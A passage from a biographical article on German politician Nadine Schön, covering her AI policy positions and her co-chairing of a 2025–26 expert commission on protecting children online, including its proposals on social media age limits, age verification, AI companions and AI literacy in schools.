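Like Schön, the commission called AI a powerful tool but "ultimately just a tool". Unlike her, it meant that AI cannot relieve politicians of finding answers to social problems. It didn't conclude that only users cause harm, and it wanted regular checks for discrimination wherever the state uses AI in decisions that affect fundamental rights. These checks would cover both the machine's result and the official's final decision. The commission also wanted research on how often officials contradict an AI recommendation, because human review offers little protection if the official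 always agrees with the machine.

The trade unionist Lothar Schröder checked the report against 21 demands of the union ver.di and found that it fully met 15. One of these was that AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times.

### After the commission

In February 2022 the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, listed Schön as a member of its expert commission on AI. Wirtschaftsrat Deutschland's *Bundesfachkommission Künstliche Intelligenz und Wertschöpfung 4.0* (2022) gives her title as deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group, so she appears there as a politician, not a technical expert. Markus Ochsner, head of the German branch of the engineering company ABB, chaired the commission. Kemmer, by then the CDU/CSU group's commissioner for AI, is on a separate list of "dialogue partners".

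The association mainly wanted to prevent overregulation and technology-specific laws. It also wanted to keep ethical principles from holding back innovation. Like the association, Schön wanted to stress the opportunities of AI, but in 2018 she had described ethics as an advantage for German companies. Her name on the list is weak evidence that she agreed with all the association's aims, or even that she went to the meetings. The list was also slightly out of date, since it still described an FDP politician by his role in the AI Enquete Commission, which had finished more than a year before.

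Schön spoke about AI again in the March 2023 interview with her group's magazine. She discussed schools and research funding, which had been among her remedies in 2018, and the EU's AI law. In her 2018 essay she had wanted Europe to have a common AI strategy and "guard rails", but had not asked for a law on AI.

The group addressed that law in its own motion, which was on the digital committee's agenda in November 2023, when Schön was still a substitute there, according to minutes from the Bundestag (2023). The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, much as the Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

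A second CDU/CSU motion called for strengthening AI as a key technology for Germany's future. Experts discussed it at a public hearing on 15 May 2024, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024). Its aim is close to that of her essay, but the motion was the group's position. The research committee was in charge of it, not the digital committee.

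## Why did she leave the Bundestag, and what has she done since?

In July 2024 Schön announced that she would not stand for the Bundestag again. She was 41 and had sat in one parliament or another for almost twenty years.

The circumstances rule out some explanations for her decision but do not fully explain it. She had not just lost an election, as she had in 2021. She also decided before the governing coalition collapsed that November, so she was not reacting to the early election. The CDU and CSU were well ahead in the polls, so she gave up a good chance of being part of a government majority again. She still took part in the coalition talks after the election of 23 February 2025, and her membership ended when the new Bundestag met on 25 March.

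Six months later, Karin Prien, the CDU minister for education, family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth, made her co-chair of the youth protection commission, an independent expert body that advises on protecting children and young people in the digital world. The subject combined her two old fields, digital and family policy. The other chair was Olaf Köller, an education researcher who runs the Leibniz Institute for Science and Mathematics Education in Kiel.

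### The commission and its work

The coalition agreement had promised such a commission. Prien asked it to analyse how digital technology benefits and harms children, and to draw up recommendations and a strategy. A presentation for a working group of the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists the commission's four subjects as AI, online protection, health and media literacy. Schön told the newspaper *Rheinische Post* that the commission would first meet on 30 September 2025, according to osna.fm's *Germany Launches Digital Child Protection Expert Panel*.

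There were 18 members, including the two chairs. Most were professors or researchers in education, psychology, law, medicine and ethics, and several ran public bodies that supervise or monitor the media. The membership list describes only Schön as a politician. The members held hearings, consulted several hundred experts and drew on workshops with children across the country. The ministry provided the secretariat.

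On 20 April 2026 the commission published a review of the situation. Its 56 recommendations followed on 24 June, published in English as *Strengthening Development, Taking Responsibility* (2026). The commission presented its final report, which contains both, at a conference in Berlin on 11 September, according to Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*. Its mandate and Schön's post ended with that report.

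All 18 members are credited with the 56 recommendations, so none can be attributed to Schön alone. In their jointly signed foreword, she and Köller reject both uncritical optimism about technology and a policy that relies on bans alone. They warn that children's digital surroundings are changing faster than the institutions meant to protect them. The foreword's tone is more worried than that of her 2018 essay.

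Schön's statements in her own name were brief and broadly uncontroversial. In April she said that protection works only when regulation, education and technical precautions go together, as heise's *Minimum age for social media* reported. In June, in a statement published in Leibniz-HBI's *Protection, Empowerment, and Participation*, she called protection, empowerment (giving children the skills to use digital technology themselves) and participation a common thread running through the recommendations.

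According to Livenet, a Swiss Christian news site, Schön said in April that she saw no real lack of regulation. This matched the review, which found that Germany had plenty of rules and projects but did not carry them out reliably. Two months later, however, the commission asked for several new rules. Her remark could still fit its proposal for social media, which was roughly to clarify an existing duty that was too vague to enforce. But it conflicts with the commission's finding that existing European law did not deal adequately with the risks of AI companions.

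### A minimum age of 13, or limits according to risk

The main European law on social media is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and protection for minors. The commission thought this too general because it does not say which measures each service must take for each age group. The European Commission has issued guidelines, but it is unclear how far they are binding. Most large platforms already set a minimum age of 13 in their own terms, but children largely ignore it because there are no effective checks.

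The commission wanted to make the platforms' duty specific and binding, and it left politicians a choice between two ways of doing so.

One was a legal minimum age of 13 for using one's own social media account, backed by effective age checks. Children under 13 could still use services shown to be suitable for them and low in risk. Protection would then loosen in steps, with one set of standards for ages 13 to 16 and another for ages 16 to 18.

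The other was to have no general age limit. EU law would instead require platforms to bar certain age groups from accounts, whole services or single functions that carry particular risks. A platform might, for example, have to block younger users from live streams or messages from strangers, but not from the rest of the service. The age threshold would depend on a risk assessment of each service.

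The age limit is easier for parents to understand, but the risk-based option fits the problem better because a homework forum and a live-streaming app are not equally dangerous. Regulators could also apply it to new functions, including AI. How well it works, though, depends heavily on who assesses the risk. If the platforms assess it themselves, protection will again depend on their goodwill, which was the commission's complaint about the present law.

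Another recommendation, a binding list of default settings for young people's accounts, would matter more to a 15-year-old than the choice between the two. It would rule out feeds sorted by algorithm, personalised advertising, endless scrolling and autoplay. Profiles would be private, only verified contacts could send messages, and the app would suggest a break every thirty minutes. The commission expected these settings to work well against excessive use and overspending, but less well against bullying among classmates and harmful content.

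### Why not 15 or 16?

Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and several other countries are considering 15 or 16. The commission rejected this for Germany. It argued that a high limit treats very different services alike and cuts young people off from news, political debate and friends. The loss would be greatest for those who have few friends or little support nearby. It also expected many teenagers to get around the limit by moving to platforms with fewer rules or by lying about their age, which would prevent platforms from giving them the safer settings for minors.

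Some of these objections also apply to a limit of 13, which would treat different services alike and which children could evade. But that limit would take away little that the platforms' own terms allow, whereas a limit of 16 would also exclude 13- to 15-year-olds, at an age when many become interested in politics.

The commission also advised against a German law, whichever option politicians chose. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in other member states, and EU law makes it hard for Germany to impose its own general requirements on them. It is also unclear how far a member state may add to the duties in the DSA. A national law could end up in court for years while raising expectations that Germany could not meet. The commission also did not want to penalise children for using services that providers had failed to make safe. Acting at the European level takes time, because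 the member states and the European Parliament have to agree on any change to the DSA.

### Age checks

An age limit depends on reliable age checks, and checks that keep out 12-year-olds have to cover adults too. The commission therefore treated age checks as a privacy issue for everyone. Platforms now largely choose their own methods, such as estimating age from a user's face or inferring it from online activity.

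The commission wanted the EU and the German government to prohibit any method that sends biometric, identity or behavioural data from the user's device. It wanted platforms to learn only whether someone is old enough, and the body that issues the proof to be separate from the one that checks it. Nobody should be able to use the data for advertising. The commission also worried that Google, Apple or Meta could become the main issuers of age proofs and so gain power from a law meant to restrain large platforms.

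If politicians choose the minimum age, the commission would use mainly the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app in which EU citizens can keep official documents. Without a general age limit it proposed three levels:

- Parents would normally set limits on the child's device, with better tools and advice than they have now.
- The device itself could check the user's age as a supplement, because some parents will not set any limits.
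- Providers of content that is illegal for minors, such as pornography, would have to ask for proof from the wallet.

The commission acknowledged that the second level makes everyone more dependent on the companies that produce the operating systems. These are mainly Apple and Google, two of the companies whose power the commission wanted to limit.

### Chatbots and AI companions

The commission considered generative AI fundamentally different from earlier digital tools such as search engines, because a chatbot produces something new and holds a conversation instead of sorting what already exists. Children may easily come to trust a chatbot as they would a person, and the commission feared misinformation, manipulation and emotional dependence. It also saw benefits, such as patient tutoring and easy access to advice.

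Its firmest AI proposal concerns AI companions, programs designed to create emotional closeness through ongoing personal conversation. It called for a statutory minimum age of 13 as an immediate measure, preferably in EU law. Providers would have to check ages reliably, choose suitable default settings for young people, guard against emotional dependence and excessive use, and make it obvious that the user is not in a relationship with a real person.

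The commission offered no alternative here, although it left the age limit open for social media, which researchers have studied for much longer. It relied on the precautionary principle, under which a state may act on a well-founded risk before the evidence is complete. One can defend the difference by arguing that a 12-year-old loses less without an artificial friend than without the app classmates use to arrange to meet. But the commission described the worsening of mental illness only as a possibility under discussion.

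A law would also need a sharper definition of "companion". The commission's glossary describes a companion as an AI conversation partner that communicates with users over a long period and may have social, emotional or advisory functions. A general chatbot could fit that description if a child talks to it every evening. The commission noted that some young people already take personal problems to such chatbots. A law covering only products sold as companions would therefore miss part of what worried the commission, but covering every chatbot would make it harder to use AI in the lower years of school.

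The commission made several smaller proposals on AI:

- Since 2021 German age ratings have taken account of how people use a product as well as what it contains, but the official lists of risks leave out chatbots and image generators. The commission wanted to add them.
- It urged parliament to pass the justice ministry's planned law against digital violence without delay, because of the rise in sexualised deepfakes, many of them of girls.
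- Toys with built-in AI should be able to carry a "child-safe AI" label, and the EU should help developers to create AI made for children.

The Federal Agency for Child and Youth Protection in the Media would draw up the criteria for the toy label. Its director, Sebastian Gutknecht, was a member of the commission, which was therefore recommending extra work, and elsewhere extra staff, for his agency, though this does not make the label a bad idea.

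### The "KI-Seepferdchen" and AI in schools

The commission wanted an AI version of the *Seepferdchen* ("little seahorse"), a beginners' swimming badge that many German children earn. Primary school children could earn the AI certificate online by learning what AI can do and where it is dangerous. They might get a logo to put on their phones or tablets, similar to the one they get after a cycling test.

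The federal agency would run a central service to get the scheme started, and the states would take over the teaching. A permanent council of experts on AI and children would keep the content up to date. The commission published the details in August in the long German version of its recommendations, *Entwicklung stärken, Verantwortung übernehmen* (2026). Schools would have to offer the certificate, but children would not have to take it. The official English summary, *Strengthening Development, Taking Responsibility* (2026), misleadingly describes "AI Seahorses" as a compulsory certificate.

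The commission said the law required the scheme. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to support AI literacy among the people who use it on their behalf, and the commission counted pupils among those people. This is a generous reading for primary schools, some of which hardly use AI. An amendment of July 2026 also clarified that the duty does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The better argument for the certificate is that children encounter chatbots early, whether or not their school uses them.

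The commission saw no possible negative effects. Yet a new course for every primary school adds to schools' work, and one of the commission's guiding principles was that schools cannot keep taking on new tasks without more staff or relief elsewhere. It expected the scheme to take three to five years to introduce, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

The commission's recommendations for secondary schools were more ambitious. Pupils already use AI to research, write and solve exercises, but they mostly teach themselves how, and teachers seldom use it systematically. The commission feared this would widen the differences between pupils. It wanted AI and recommendation algorithms in the curriculum, more computer science, further training for teachers and AI tools made for schools. It saw particular promise in chatbots that use questions to guide pupils to an answer instead of supplying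 it.

The commission also proposed measuring whether these steps work. The 2029 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, will include AI literacy, with results due in 2030. The proposals for schools fit what Schön had asked for in 2018, but other members had much more expertise in teaching.

The commission also wanted to ban private phone use throughout the school day up to and including grade 7, when pupils are about 13. From grade 8, schools would agree rules with their pupils.

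### How others received the proposals

In April the ministry had said that Prien would wait for the final report before drawing conclusions, but she drew them on 24 June, eleven weeks before the report appeared. Köver (2026) reported in _Expert*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor_ that Prien called a statutory age limit of 13 the right approach in principle, together with effective age checks and graded protection up to 18. Prien had favoured a minimum age before the commission finished its work, so the recommendations probably did more to justify her preference than to form it.

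It was unclear whether the government shared Prien's preference. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had first shown sympathy for a social media ban and then opposed one.

Köver, who writes for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, thought the commission had passed the decision back to the politicians. That is fair on age limits, the question that interested the public most. Prien had asked for specific recommendations, and the commission gave two conflicting ones. The text does not name supporters of either, so it does not show which one Schön preferred. But the commission narrowed the choice considerably by ruling out a limit of 15 or 16, a purely German law and penalties for children.

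Press coverage sometimes made the disagreement look larger than it was. The headline of *Kinder im Netz* in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger contrasted the minister's push for an age limit with the experts' recommendation of other options, but the limit of 13 was also one of the experts' options.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, called the recommendations right on many points and was pleased that the commission had also proposed a risk-based approach. Its members include companies that an age limit would affect, so this preference is unsurprising. But the Bundesjugendring, the national association of youth organisations, has no such commercial interest, and it also welcomed a debate that went beyond bans and age limits (*Expert Commission on the Protection of Children and Young People*).

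The Social Democratic (SPD) parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU's coalition partner, wrote in *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt stärken* (2026) that the recommendations largely matched its own February paper. The child and youth welfare association AGJ was broadly positive in *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*, but saw a conceptual gap in the commission's approach to child protection.

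The practical doubts were mostly about enforcement. ntv's *Priens Social-Media-Altersgrenze steht vor vielen Problemen* (2026) reported the day after the presentation that experts saw many obstacles to Prien's age limit and that the platforms did not consider age checks their responsibility. The commission had anticipated the platforms' position by asking for binding rules, but only the EU can impose them effectively.

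Prien's position gained support there on 13 July, when a panel advising the European Commission recommended EU-wide restrictions on social media for children up to 13, according to ntv's *EU-Experten empfehlen Social-Media-Schranken bis 13 Jahre* (2026). The Commission planned to examine the advice before making its own proposals.
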